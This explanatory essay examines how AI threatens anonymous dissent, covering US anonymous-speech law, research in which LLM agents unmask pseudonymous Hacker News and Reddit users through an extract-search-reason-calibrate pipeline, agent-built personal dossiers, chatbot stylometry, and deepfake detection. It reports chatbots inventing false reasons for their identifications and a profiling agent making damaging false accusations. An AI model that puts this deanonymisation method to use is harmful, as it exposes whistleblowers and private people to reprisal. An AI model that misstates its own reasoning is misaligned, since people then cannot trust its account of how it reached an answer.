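# When AI can unmask anonymous speakers and fabricate evidence: effects on dissent, deniability and attribution

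## What do anonymity and evidence do for people who dissent?

Anonymous dissent is criticism of a government, an employer or another powerful body by someone who withholds their name. It has a long history in pamphlets, newspapers and leaked papers. It depends on opponents finding it hard to identify the critic and on readers having some reason to believe what the critic shows them. Artificial intelligence (AI) can affect both, because it can help link unsigned writing to a person and can produce convincing forgeries.

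In an invented case, an engineer works for a company that makes insulin pumps. Internal test reports show that one model sometimes delivers the wrong dose, but the company tells its customers that the fault doesn't exist. The engineer opens an account on a public forum as "Kestrel", posts six pages of the reports and adds a few paragraphs explaining the figures.

Kestrel needs to stay unidentified, since the company could dismiss the engineer, sue, or quietly keep anyone else in the industry from hiring them. Kestrel also needs people to believe the reports, since a leak that everyone takes for a hoax won't get anything done about the pumps. These needs conflict, because a photograph of a staff badge would persuade many readers but would also help the company find the engineer.

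### Who knows the name

People use the word "anonymous" for several arrangements. In *Anonymous Political Speech*, the legal scholars Post and Nunziato reserve "true anonymity" for speech with no attribution, such as an unsigned leaflet on a windshield, and use "pseudonymity" for speech under a false or fictitious name. Kestrel is a lasting pseudonym. Readers can look back over Kestrel's posts and judge whether the writer has been right so far, which they can't do with a single unsigned leaflet. But the shared name also links the posts, so a careless detail in any one of them can expose who wrote them all.

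With confidentiality, somebody knows the name and has promised to keep it secret. If the engineer took the reports to a journalist, the journalist could check that the engineer worked there and then publish the story without naming the source. The engineer's safety would then depend on the journalist's promise and ability to keep it under legal pressure.

Many online pseudonyms are also confidentiality arrangements, in which the platform knows who the users are but other users don't. In *Dendrite International v. John Doe No. 3*, a case about anonymous posts on a financial message board, the New Jersey Superior Court (2001) described how Yahoo ran such boards. Users posted under invented names, but Yahoo first collected their real names, postal addresses and email addresses. Yahoo promised in its privacy policy to keep these private as a general rule, except where the law required disclosure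 or a user might be injuring somebody.

Practical obscurity is the protection people get when facts about them are public but so scattered that finding and combining them takes more work than anyone will do. It doesn't depend on a promise of confidentiality. The U.S. Supreme Court used the phrase in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), a dispute over access to an FBI "rap sheet", a compiled list of one person's arrests, charges and convictions. Courts might already have made every entry public, but the entries covered decades and were held in different courthouses, so they would have been very hard to find and compile, as Salem Press explains in its account of the case. The Court therefore kept the compiled list private, even though its parts might not be.

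Kestrel relies on the same thing, probably without thinking about it. The engineer has given conference talks, reviewed a few books online and argued about cycling on another forum, all in public. Somebody who compared all of that with Kestrel's posts might notice the same turns of phrase and the same complaint about the same supplier, but until recently hardly anybody had the time to do it.

### Is it genuine, and who made it?

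Authenticating the reports means establishing that they are what they appear to be, in this case the company's own unaltered test results. Attributing something means establishing who made it. The engineer wants people to attribute the reports to the company's laboratory but not to find out who wrote the forum post. The company may instead want people to doubt the reports and find out who wrote the post.

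Who posted the reports and whether they are genuine are separate questions. The reports could be genuine, but someone who found them on a train could have posted them to the forum. Or the company could correctly trace the post to the engineer, and the engineer could still have doctored the figures.

The answers to both questions are usually uncertain, and two ideas from probability help in handling them. Suppose someone leaves a rude, unsigned note in green ink in the kitchen of an office where 100 people work. A manager then spots a green pen on Dana's desk. If Dana wrote the note, the manager would more or less expect to find a green pen there. If Dana did not, the chance of finding one is about 5 percent, because one in twenty of the staff keeps a green pen. The pen is therefore about 20 times as probable if Dana wrote the note as if Dana did not, and this number is called its likelihood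 ratio.

The manager also needs the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is before anyone looks at the evidence. Here one person among 100 is the culprit, so the odds that Dana did it start at 1 to 99. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 20 gives 20 to 99, or a probability of about 17 percent. Counting people gives the same answer, because around five innocent people in the office own a green pen and so does the culprit, which makes Dana one of six. With the same evidence, the probability would be near 69 percent in an office of ten people and about 0.2 percent in a company of 10,000.

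The likelihood ratio also applies to forgery. Kestrel's reports carry the company's letterhead. Genuine reports would, and so would any competent fake, so the letterhead has a likelihood ratio close to one and should not change anyone's view of whether the reports are real. An odd detail that outsiders could not have known, and that someone can check, is much stronger evidence.

### What American law protects, and against whom

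Anonymous political argument is older than the United States. The best-known American example is the Federalist Papers, which Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote as "Publius" to urge ratification of the Constitution. Statisticians much later tried to determine who wrote the disputed essays by counting words. Opponents of ratification wrote as "Cato", "Centinel", "Brutus" and "The Federal Farmer". Two centuries later, in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court still had to use "believed to be" and "probably" when identifying the men behind some of those names.

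The constitutional protection came later, beginning with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). In 1956 Alabama's attorney general sued to expel the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the civil rights organisation, and obtained an order for the names and addresses of all its members in the state. The NAACP handed over nearly everything else, including its officers' names, but refused to identify its ordinary members. A state court held it in contempt and raised the fine to $100,000. The Supreme Court threw out the judgment. The NAACP had shown, without contradiction, that members whose names came out had lost jobs and faced economic reprisals and threats of physical coercion. Alabama argued that private citizens did those things, not the state, but the justices answered that the private pressure could take hold only after the state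 had used its power to extract the names.

*NAACP v. Alabama* thus protects members of a group against a government that demands the group's list, but the protection is not absolute. The justices distinguished an earlier decision that had let New York demand the Ku Klux Klan's roster, because of the Klan's record of violence and intimidation. In April 2026 the Court applied the principle again, ruling unanimously for First Choice, a chain of anti-abortion pregnancy centres whose donors' names New Jersey had subpoenaed. Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026) explains that the subpoena itself counted as an injury, so First Choice could go to federal court without waiting for a state court to enforce it. Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026)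 quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion that such demands chill association even when only officials will see the names. The Court did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful.

The U.S. Supreme Court protected the anonymity of individual leafleters in *Talley v. California* (1960). Los Angeles prohibited any handbill that did not carry the name and address of the people who wrote and distributed it. Talley was fined $10 for handing out leaflets that called for a boycott of merchants who sold the products of manufacturers that discriminated in hiring. The Court struck down the ordinance. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that persecuted groups had often been able to criticise oppressive laws "either anonymously or not at all". He cited John Penry and John Udal, two Puritan ministers condemned in Elizabethan England over the authorship and printing of books. Penry was executed, and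 Udal died as a result of his confinement.

*McIntyre* extended the protection to elections, where the state's reasons for requiring a name are strongest. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax outside a meeting at an Ohio middle school. Some bore her name and others only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". A school official complained, and the state elections commission fined her $100. After her death, the justices ruled in her favor by seven votes to two. The majority called anonymous pamphleteering "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent" and said that Ohio could punish fraud directly without outlawing all unsigned election literature. It did not rule out a narrower identification requirement.

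Most of this would not help Kestrel much. No statute requires Kestrel to sign. The threat is a lawsuit, in which the company asks a court to make the forum hand over the account details, and here the *Dendrite* decision matters. Dendrite, a company supplying the pharmaceutical industry, wanted to sue several Yahoo posters. One of them, "xxplrr", had written that it was changing its accounting to inflate its earnings. The New Jersey judges set out what a company must do before a court will unmask anyone:

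1. It must try to notify the poster, including by a message on the same board, and the court must allow time to object.
2. It must quote the exact statements it complains of.
3. It must produce enough evidence for each element of its legal claim to make a case on its face.
4. The court must then weigh the poster's right to speak anonymously against the strength of that case and the need for the name.

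Dendrite could not show that xxplrr's posts had harmed it, so the poster stayed anonymous. The trial judge let Dendrite seek the names of two other posters, who were current or former employees according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Legal Protections for Anonymous Speech in New Jersey*.

A companion case should also worry the engineer. In *Immunomedics, Inc. v. Doe*, which the New Jersey Superior Court decided on the same day, the company argued that a poster called "Moonshine" was an employee who had broken a confidentiality agreement. The New Jersey Law Journal (2001) described the two decisions as counterweights, with *Dendrite* making it harder to unmask posters for defamation and *Immunomedics* giving companies some hope. Kestrel is therefore better protected as a critic than as a leaker, because a company that sues for defamation has to show that the statements harmed it, while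 a company that sues over leaked documents can point to the documents. The same court loosened the test further in *Warren Hospital v. John Does*, which concerned people who had allegedly hacked into an employer's internal network to send defamatory messages to staff.

A larger gap is that these decisions limit only people who use legal force to get a name, whether through a statute, a production order or a subpoena. Governments keep trying to do so. The Free Speech Center's *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026) reports a challenge to dozens of current grand jury subpoenas. But none of the decisions stops an employer, or anyone else, from reading Kestrel's posts, comparing them with staff emails and drawing a conclusion, which requires no judge. Most of the protection for people in Kestrel's position has come from practical obscurity,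 which no court in these cases was asked to guarantee against private guesswork.

Other countries protect anonymous speech less, at least around elections. In his dissent in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n*, Justice Antonin Scalia (1995) listed Australia, Canada and England as democracies whose statutes prohibited anonymous campaigning. He added that every American state except California also prohibited it.

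### The case against anonymity

Scalia used that list to argue that legislators in dozens of places, who had run for office themselves, had all concluded that signatures improve campaigns. People who must sign are "much less likely to lie", Scalia wrote, and most are reluctant to be publicly associated with a smear even when it is true. Anonymity also makes impersonation easier, and Scalia's examples included a fake United Mine Workers newspaper put together by Republican campaign staff. In *Talley*, Justice Tom Clark made a similar complaint on behalf of the accused. Talley's leaflet was meant to damage named businesses, and Clark thought that anyone who does that in writing should answer for it just as a speaker on a platform does.

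These claims about how people behave are plausible, though neither dissent offered measurements to support them. Anyone who has read an unmoderated comment section has seen the abuse that anonymity allows, and defenders of anonymity concede the problem. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (The Argument, 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper accepts a flood of abuse from pseudonymous accounts in exchange for hearing important things that people would lose their jobs for saying. The harm from a false accusation is harder to dismiss because it falls on one person. If Kestrel's reports were forged and named a colleague as having signed off the faulty pumps, that colleague would have nobody to confront.

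Scalia's answer was to require signatures but exempt anyone who could show a reasonable probability of threats or reprisals. But an individual normally has to come forward to ask for an exemption. The justices recognized this problem in 1958, when they let the NAACP speak for its members because making each member claim the right personally would have destroyed that right. Kestrel has no association to do that. The *Dendrite* procedure comes closer to being fair, since the poster can object while still unnamed and the accuser gets the name after producing evidence. However, it fails some people who have suffered harm and cannot yet prove it.

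AI systems make it easy to compare an unsigned post with everything a person has published under their own name, which removes much of the effort that made anonymous writers hard to identify. They also make it easy to convincingly fake a test report, photograph or voice recording, so readers can no longer assume that a detailed record is probably real because faking it would take too much work.

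## How well can AI identify an anonymous writer?

In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by nearly half a million subscribers, with numbers in place of their names, and offered a prize to whoever could best use the ratings to improve its recommendations. In 2008 two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, showed that subscribers could still be identified. Someone who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings, and their dates to within two weeks, could pick out that subscriber's record 99 percent of the time, even if two of the ratings were wrong. Narayanan and Shmatikov then compared the records with reviews on the Internet Movie Database, a public website, and found matches.

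Deanonymisation means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous record to a real person. The Netflix method gave rare films more weight than popular ones, since two records that share an obscure Hungarian drama are much more likely to belong to one person than two that share *Titanic*. It named someone only when one candidate matched clearly better than the rest. A few details can also single people out in other structured records. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) recount in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that a zip code, birth date and gender single out 87 percent of Americans, and that four known places and times single out 95 percent of the people in a set of mobile phone records.

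The 2012 paper *On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification* tested stylometry, which identifies authors from measurable writing habits, such as how often they use "which" or a semicolon. Narayanan and colleagues collected posts from 100,000 blogs, held a few back and had a computer program guess who had written them. Its first guess was right a little more than 20 percent of the time. When they let the program skip doubtful cases, more than 80 percent of its answers were right, but it identified only half as many bloggers, or roughly one in ten. The method requires the investigator to already have samples of a blogger's signed writing.

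Most people who posted under pseudonyms faced less risk than that. Forum posts aren't organized like a table of ratings, and someone with the skill to work through them by hand would do so only for an important target. Lermen's team mention one mass unmasking that relied on a technical flaw rather than on the writing. The way a gossip forum for economists generated usernames let researchers recover the internet addresses behind 66 percent of its posts.

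### Finding one person on the open web

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can extract facts from untidy posts. In February 2026 Lermen and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, tested whether that was enough to unmask people. They began with an AI agent, a language model that can search the web, open pages and decide what to look for next.

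The researchers needed people whose real names they could check, so they selected 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn profile on their user page. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles, web addresses and projects that would have led straight to the person. It left in employers, universities, hobbies and the names of colleagues. The agent then had to identify the person from the summary.

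The method named the right person 226 times, named the wrong person 25 times, and otherwise gave no answer. Its precision, the share of its identifications that were correct, was 90 percent (226 of 251). Its recall, the share of findable people it correctly identified, was 67 percent (226 of 338). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might have needed hours.

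The agent did worse on the discussion site Reddit. It identified 13 of 25 academics and named the wrong person five times. Of 36 people who had posted about careers in software, it identified nine and named the wrong person once. After the researchers removed direct identifiers, many of the career posts discussed software only in general terms and mentioned no employer or project.

All of those people had made their names public, and the researchers hid them again for the test. A smaller experiment drew on interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI, which Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had published after redacting parts of the transcripts to protect the scientists. Another researcher, Tianshi Li, had already matched six of 24 scientists to their published papers. Lermen's team tried 33 who had talked about past research, and believe their agent correctly identified nine.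 For two others, it named people whose academic profiles contradicted the transcripts, and for the remaining 22 it refused or gave no answer. The researchers had no answer key, so they judged the matches by hand and can't be certain of the nine. Of their experiments, this came closest to unmasking people who were actually anonymous. If the nine matches are right, redaction failed for about a quarter of the people they tried.

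### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

An agent on the open web is hard to study because it gives only one answer per person, and nobody can easily tell how much the search engine contributed. The researchers therefore also built a fixed four-step procedure and ran it on lists of accounts they had collected in advance. Kestrel, the engineer who leaked the insulin pump reports, can serve as an example target.

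1. **Extract.** A language model reads everything the account has posted and writes a short summary of whatever might distinguish its owner. Kestrel's would mention medical devices, a grudge against a certain supplier and perhaps cycling. The model does the same for every candidate.
2. **Search.** Software turns each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A computer can compare one embedding with tens of thousands of others almost instantly, and returns a shortlist of the closest.
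3. **Reason.** A language model reads the shortlist and picks the likeliest candidate, or nobody. In two of the three tests a stronger model then looked at that one pair again.
4. **Calibrate.** Each proposed match gets a score for how convincing it is, and the researchers accept only matches above a cut-off. Raising the cut-off means fewer identifications, but more of them are right.

When the researchers matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, the reasoning step contributed the most, raising recall at 99 percent precision from 4.4 to 45.1 percent. The search step usually shortlists the right person but often fails to rank them first. In one Reddit test, the right account ranked first about 60 percent of the time and in the top 15 more than 80 percent of the time. Reasoning can pick out the right account when search ranks it lower on the shortlist. In that test, however, calibration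 added more than reasoning did. At 99 percent precision, search alone found 16.0 percent of the users, and adding reasoning raised that to 20.3 percent. Calibration, in which a model compares the proposed matches with one another and ranks them by how convincing they are, then raised it to 38.4 percent.

Lermen and colleagues ran the procedure on three sets of accounts. For one, they started from LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among 89,000 Hacker News users. For the other two, they split each Reddit user's history in two and tried to match the halves. One set had a year's gap between the halves, and the other separated what people wrote in the main film forum from what they wrote in smaller ones. The older method in the table is the Netflix approach, adapted to each set.

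| What they matched | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Older method, 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit user before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |
| Reddit user in two sets of film forums | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |

The gap between the last two columns somewhat overstates the new method's advantage. The Netflix approach was built for ratings, so it was bound to struggle with conversation, and the comparison included no stylometric system like the one from 2012. The researchers also reported two results for the same 89,000 candidates at the same precision: 45.1 percent here and 33.0 percent when they studied the effect of crowd size. Between a third and a half is a safer estimate. Either figure is hundreds of times higher than the older method's.

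The film test probably matters most to ordinary users, even though it looks like a failure. The summaries contained only film opinions, so the model had no city or job to work with, and nearly half the users had mentioned only one film in both places. At 90 percent precision, the method found 3.1 percent of those users, 8.4 percent of users with two to four films in common, 23.2 percent of those with five to nine, and 48.1 percent of the 241 users with ten or more. These people had just kept talking about films and had disclosed nothing they would have thought of as personal.

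### Larger crowds, and smaller ones

A real investigator might have to search millions of accounts. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90 percent precision fell from 68.3 percent with 1,000 candidates to 55.2 percent with 89,000. The decline is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with recall dropping about nine points for each tenfold increase in candidates. Lermen and colleagues extended the line and estimated recall of about 45 percent with a million candidates and 27 percent with 100 million. For the Reddit accounts with the year's gap, the figure for a million was about 35 percent.

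These are guesses, and the researchers call the Reddit one coarse. They fitted a line to three points, the largest at 10,000 candidates, and extended it to a pool a hundred times larger. There is also reason to expect accuracy to fall below that line as the pool grows. The shortlist stays the same length, so the right person will be left off it more often as more people with similar writing are added, and the reasoning step can only choose from the shortlist.

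Kestrel's employer has an easier problem because perhaps 60 people could have opened the test reports. With groups of that size, the LinkedIn test reached recall of 82 to 90 percent. But 60 engineers at one company share an employer, a city, a profession and most of their jargon, so the details that distinguished Hacker News users in the test would distinguish the engineers less well. The company would have to rely on details like the cycling.

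### How the test accounts differ from real ones

Lermen and colleagues say that Hacker News accounts whose owners link to their LinkedIn profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. The owners aren't hiding, and they have probably discussed their employers and projects freely for years. Removing their names afterwards doesn't make their posts read like those of someone who was careful from the beginning.

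The split Reddit accounts have a different problem, because both halves come from one person on one site, in the same frame of mind. Someone with a public account and a secret one may behave differently on each. The test with the one-year gap also included only people with at least 200 comments spread over three years or more. In all the headline results, every account the researchers searched for was in the list, which an investigator usually can't know.

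So the recall figures are probably too high for people who are trying to hide. The researchers argue that precision is more likely to carry over, because a method that makes no guess when the evidence is weak should not make more wrong guesses about ordinary accounts. That is plausible, but they could not test it because nobody has a list of the real names behind truly anonymous accounts.

The models may have read the Reddit and Hacker News posts during training and made some matches from memory, which would inflate the results. The researchers' best evidence against this is that letting the model reason for longer raised recall in the LinkedIn test from 36.0 to 45.1 percent at the strictest setting, which memory alone wouldn't explain. The results could also understate what AI can do now, because the strongest model they used to check matches came out in December 2025 and models have improved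 since then.

### Starting from the name

In December 2026 some of the same researchers published a study of the reverse task, profiling a person whose identity is already known. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) had an agent write dossiers on consenting volunteers, using only sources that anyone can query. The agent also answered intrusive questions about volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts, and did as well as professional investigators at one eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers who read their own dossiers rated them highly accurate, and their median estimate of the time a person would have needed to produce one was 30 hours.

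Some findings came from combining facts that were harmless separately. One volunteer's family email domain was an abbreviation of their street and house number. A timeline of another volunteer's past and present relationships showed an overlap, which the volunteer admitted was an affair they had thought "well hidden". The agent could also work out a programmer's time zone from the time stamps on their published code.

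The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 gives more details in *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), roughly "AI can already dox everyone". By its account, three experienced private investigators and the agent investigated the same seven volunteers, answering 88 questions in all. The investigators, who could use AI and their usual professional tools, averaged 55 percent after about four hours, at a cost of $284. The agent reached 55 percent for $16 and 78 percent for $70. Seven people is a small sample, and the investigators could not knock on doors or telephone anyone, which is a good part of their usual work.

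The dossiers covered about 140 people. According to 爱范儿, the average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. The 89 volunteers who read theirs in full rated them 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy, and 80 percent found at least one thing that shocked them. But 97 percent also found at least one mistake. The agent inferred that one volunteer had a sister from a Facebook account the family had opened for its cat. It falsely accused another of exaggerating their achievements, which the volunteer said could end a career. Volunteers judged that 13 percent of the false statements they reviewed could do serious harm.

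The important detail for Kestrel is that the agent found pseudonymous social media accounts that some volunteers had used for years. The article gives no rate for this, so it may be uncommon, but it suggests that someone could look for Kestrel by compiling dossiers on all 60 people who could have opened the reports, without starting from Kestrel's posts. At $100 each, the dossiers would cost $6,000. Professionals would charge about $2,200 a person for the same work, according to the article, or $132,000 in total. Plenty of companies might spend $6,000 to find out who had embarrassed them, but few would spend $132,000.

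### Identifying people by style alone

The ETH Zurich methods work mostly from what people say. Traditional stylometry looks only at how they write and tries to ignore subject matter, since many different people write about cycling, for example. Someone could therefore remove every personal fact from a post and still leave clues to their identity in the writing style.

In The Argument, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving AI chatbots 125 words from her unpublished column about a Ukrainian television comedy and asking who wrote them. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had just released, named her. ChatGPT suggested Matthew Yglesias, and Google's Gemini suggested Scott Alexander, both well-known bloggers. Piper had switched off the features that would have told Claude who she was, and a friend got the same answer on his own computer.

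A political column is an easy case because the number of columnists is limited. Piper then tried kinds of writing she had never published. Opus 4.7 named her as the author of a school progress report, a film review, and about 500 words of a fantasy novel. It also named her as the author of a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier, though the essay was about debating, which she has written about elsewhere.

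The reasons Claude and ChatGPT gave for their identifications were often nonsense. For example, Claude claimed that people in Piper's social circle are known to love the film she had reviewed, which as far as she knows isn't true. Piper thinks the models pick up habits in the prose that they can't describe, and make up reasons afterwards. If so, asking a model why it identified someone reveals little about whether the identification is sound.

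Piper's reputation could explain part of this. A reader commenting on the article pointed out that she is known for giving models this test, so a model that has read about it might offer her name whenever a text sounds a bit like hers. This fits one of Piper's own results. When she gave Claude passages a friend had written in a private chat channel, it named two other members of the channel, one of them Piper. Giving the model a lot of similar prose by other people and counting how often it named Piper would settle the question, but nobody seems to have done that.

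Others repeated the test with mixed results. One prolific blogger found that Opus 4.7 and the current ChatGPT and Gemini models all named him from three short unpublished passages, one of them an email about ventilation at a dance hall. None of the models identified him from four of his college application drafts from 2003. A much less well-known blogger was named from two paragraphs written that day on a subject he had hardly ever mentioned online. For other people the test failed even with a whole draft, and one thought that the successes had more to do with topic than with style. The writer Gwern Branwen keeps an index of such reports, the *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* (2023), named after a nickname for the ability. Its 2026 entries include several about Opus 4.7 and one about Claude Fable, another Anthropic model.

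After Anthropic released Opus 4.8, the ability seemed to fade. The lesser-known blogger reported that the model refused much more often and never identified him correctly when it did guess. Another writer found it inconsistent, since it recognised one of his unpublished posts but missed another that Opus 4.7 had got. Users disagreed about why. Anthropic may have trained the model to avoid the task, or the new version may have been worse at several things, including this one. These scattered trials by people curious about their own prose lack the large samples and answer keys of the ETH Zurich work. They show that a current model can sometimes name a well-published author from a paragraph or two, but they can't establish how often.

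### Who is still hard to identify

Piper also tried friends who publish little or nothing under their own names. The models couldn't identify any of them, and one friend's text was attributed to another. She concludes that people with no significant signed writing online are safe for now, which makes sense because these methods all need existing writing to match against. If someone has always written under one pseudonym, a model may recognise the pseudonym without identifying the person behind it.

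Kestrel isn't in that position, having given conference talks and written book reviews. Having no public prose also protects a writer less at work than on the internet, because an employer holds years of staff emails. The public tests don't cover identifying a writer from those emails. The short list of possible authors would make it easier, but colleagues pick up each other's phrases, which would make it harder. Piper noticed the same thing among her friends, whose shared habits of speech led the model to the right group but the wrong person.

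People whose posts are sparse or generic are also hard to find, like the career posters on Reddit and the film fans with one title in common. Hacker News and Reddit are mostly English-language sites, so these rates may not hold for a dissident writing in Uyghur or Amharic. They could be lower, because that writer may have far less signed text online for comparison. But a government that can demand records from the platforms doesn't depend on public text.

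### Can writers protect themselves?

Posting less helps. In the film test, recall at 90 percent precision was roughly fifteen times higher for users with ten or more films in common than for users with one. The risk depends on the overlap between what someone says under each name, so keeping the subjects apart also helps. Kestrel would be safer posting the reports once, with no remarks about suppliers or bicycles, than running an account for a year. But a long record of accurate posts is one reason readers trust a pseudonym. Posting less also does nothing about what is already online, including things other people have posted.

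Removing obvious identifiers protects writers much less. The Hacker News experiment in effect tested this, because a language model had already removed the names, links and handles, and the agent still identified two thirds of the people. Anthropic's redacted interviews are further evidence of this.

Having a model rewrite the text goes further, and Piper expects that careful writers will have to do this or deliberately write in a different style. It ought to work fairly well against stylometry, since it replaces the author's habits with the model's. But she didn't test it, and at least one writer reports that Opus 4.7 recognised a story even though a model had written about 40 percent of it. Rewriting also leaves the facts unchanged, and the ETH Zurich methods rely on facts. Lermen and colleagues note that even text that a language model has specially anonymised keeps some of its meaning,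 and with it some clues. To remove those, Kestrel would have to cut the details that make the leak worth reading. An engineer who pastes a draft into a commercial chatbot also gives another company a copy of the original.

False information offered little protection in the only trial there is. According to 爱范儿, a volunteer in the profiling study planted harmless lies online before the agent started, including an invented girlfriend thanked in a paper's acknowledgements, a wrong birth year and altered internship dates. The agent used an extra 5 percent of its budget because of the girlfriend, and the other lies had no effect. The dossier described its subject as engaging in deliberate mild obfuscation. This was one person with a handful of lies, so a more determined effort might work better. But a system that cross-checks its sources is good at detecting contradictions, and a profile full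 of them could itself draw attention.

An anonymous writer can't control whether a model refuses to identify them. The example of Opus 4.8 suggests that a company can make its model much less useful for identifying writers, whether or not Anthropic intended that. 爱范儿 reports that 42 percent of participants in the profiling study thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile individuals, and 14 percent thought they should usually help. The researchers want companies to test models for intrusive investigation before release, as they already do for hacking.

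In practice, refusals have been inconsistent. The tests in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) included 17 requests to target individuals, such as unmasking an anonymous account or predicting from public posts who would attend a protest. When asked to profile someone from a name and a city, ChatGPT described in general terms how an investigator would do it. When asked to sort large numbers of people by their politics, it described suitable methods but declined to write working code.

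Such a refusal stops lazy users but barely slows competent ones. Lermen and colleagues have a deeper reason for pessimism. Their procedure consists of summarising, searching and ranking, which companies sell models to do, and no single step looks like an attempt to unmask anyone. Still, stopping lazy users has some value, because they are the new danger. A determined investigator could always have tried to identify Kestrel. AI adds the irritated manager who would never have hired an investigator but might paste a post into a chatbot.

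Platforms decide whether to limit scraping, the automated copying of a site's pages. Lermen and colleagues suggest capping how fast anyone can download user data, detecting automated collection and restricting bulk exports. These measures would hinder someone trying to unmask a whole forum, who would need data from every account. They can't protect older posts that have already been copied, such as the publicly circulating archives of comments that the researchers used to build their Reddit tests. They also do little to protect a single target. The agent that identified 226 Hacker News users worked from one summary at a time and ordinary web searches, and a company that suspects 60 employees can open their public pages in a browser.

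## When do people stop believing genuine evidence?

Even without finding the engineer, the company that makes Kestrel's insulin pumps could tell customers and reporters that somebody used AI to fabricate the six pages of test reports, and hope that enough of them believe it. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for what a person gains by falsely calling genuine evidence fake. The dividend is larger when people think a stranger could easily have produced the evidence, and when nobody can check whether it's genuine.

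### How cheap fakes weaken a real video

Suppose there's a rumour that a city official took a bribe, and a sensible listener thinks it's 10 percent likely to be true. Then a video appears in which the official pockets an envelope of cash. If the rumour is true, there might be a 20 percent chance that somebody filmed the handover and released the film. If it's false, somebody must have fabricated the video, and when that took actors and a film crew, the chance of it happening might have been 0.2 percent. The video is therefore 100 times as likely if the rumour is true, a likelihood ratio of 100. This raises the odds from 1:9 to 100:9, so the listener should now be about 92 percent sure.

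Now suppose that anyone with a grudge can make the same video in an afternoon, so that the chance of a fake rises to 4 percent. The likelihood ratio falls to 5, the odds rise only to 5 to 9, and the listener ends up about 36 percent sure. A genuine video that would have made the listener almost certain of the bribe now leaves them thinking it probably didn't happen.

These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to others. If the listener had initially thought the rumour 50 percent probable, a video with a ratio of 5 would still bring them to 83 percent. Easily made fakes therefore do the most damage to surprising claims, and people who leak documents are usually trying to establish something surprising. Several recordings can make up for the lost credibility. Three with a ratio of 5 each would multiply the odds by 125 and bring the original listener to about 93 percent. But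 this works only if the recordings come from people who could not have cooperated, because a forger who makes one video can make three just as easily.

A listener also has to guess how common fakes are, and can guess wrong. In CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, digital forgery expert Hany Farid estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. Someone who applied that figure to recordings from court reporters or police body cameras would reject a lot of genuine evidence.

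### Can people see the difference?

The ratio would recover if viewers could pick out the fakes. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested this with 271 real clips of a person speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio, and 2,420 imitations from seven recent video generators. Viewers watched each five-second clip without sound. They recognised 76.0 percent of the real clips but caught only 52.6 percent of the fakes, about what they would have caught by guessing. People caught 74.5 and 69.8 percent of the fakes in two collections of older deepfakes, which mostly alter a face or its movements.

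How well people spot a fake depends a good deal on how it was made. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), 87 people watched 18 real clips and 18 fakes. They were good at spotting fakes that a generator had made by animating a still picture, and bad at spotting those made from a written description alone. They caught about half of the fakes made by outpainting, in which AI extends a real shot beyond its original frame.

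In the *DF26* test, people judged 76.0 percent of real clips and 47.4 percent of fakes to be real. A judgment of "real" therefore had a likelihood ratio of only 1.6, meaning that people were 1.6 times as likely to make it about a real clip as about a fake.

| What viewers judged | Fakes caught | Real clips recognised | Likelihood ratio of "looks real" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People speaking, seven generators (Shykula and colleagues) | 52.6% | 76.0% | 1.6 |
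| Animated still pictures (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 79% | 64% | 3.0 |
| Real shots extended by AI (same study) | 49% | 64% | 1.3 |
| Clips made from a written description (same study) | 43% | 64% | 1.1 |

In the bribery example, a listener who studies the video and decides that it looks real multiplies the odds of 5 to 9 by 1.6. That gives 8 to 9, or 47 percent. Looking carefully is worth doing, but it recovers only a small part of the drop from 92 percent.

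People seem to have a fair idea of how poorly they distinguish real video from AI-generated video. In *Sure Enough to Share*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 973 American adults judge 18 silent clips of ordinary scenes, half of them AI-generated. Participants averaged 62.5 percent correct, close to the average of about 62 percent they had predicted beforehand. But they placed themselves nearly 13 percentile points too high relative to other adults. Those who were overconfident about individual clips were also more inclined to call clips real and more willing to share them.

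Everyone in these tests knew that some of the clips were fakes and was looking for them, but people scrolling through their phones usually aren't. That would make it harder to tell real clips from fakes in everyday life than in the laboratory. However, viewers outside the laboratory can also see who posted a clip and whether anyone else filmed the same event, while participants had only five seconds of silent video to judge from.

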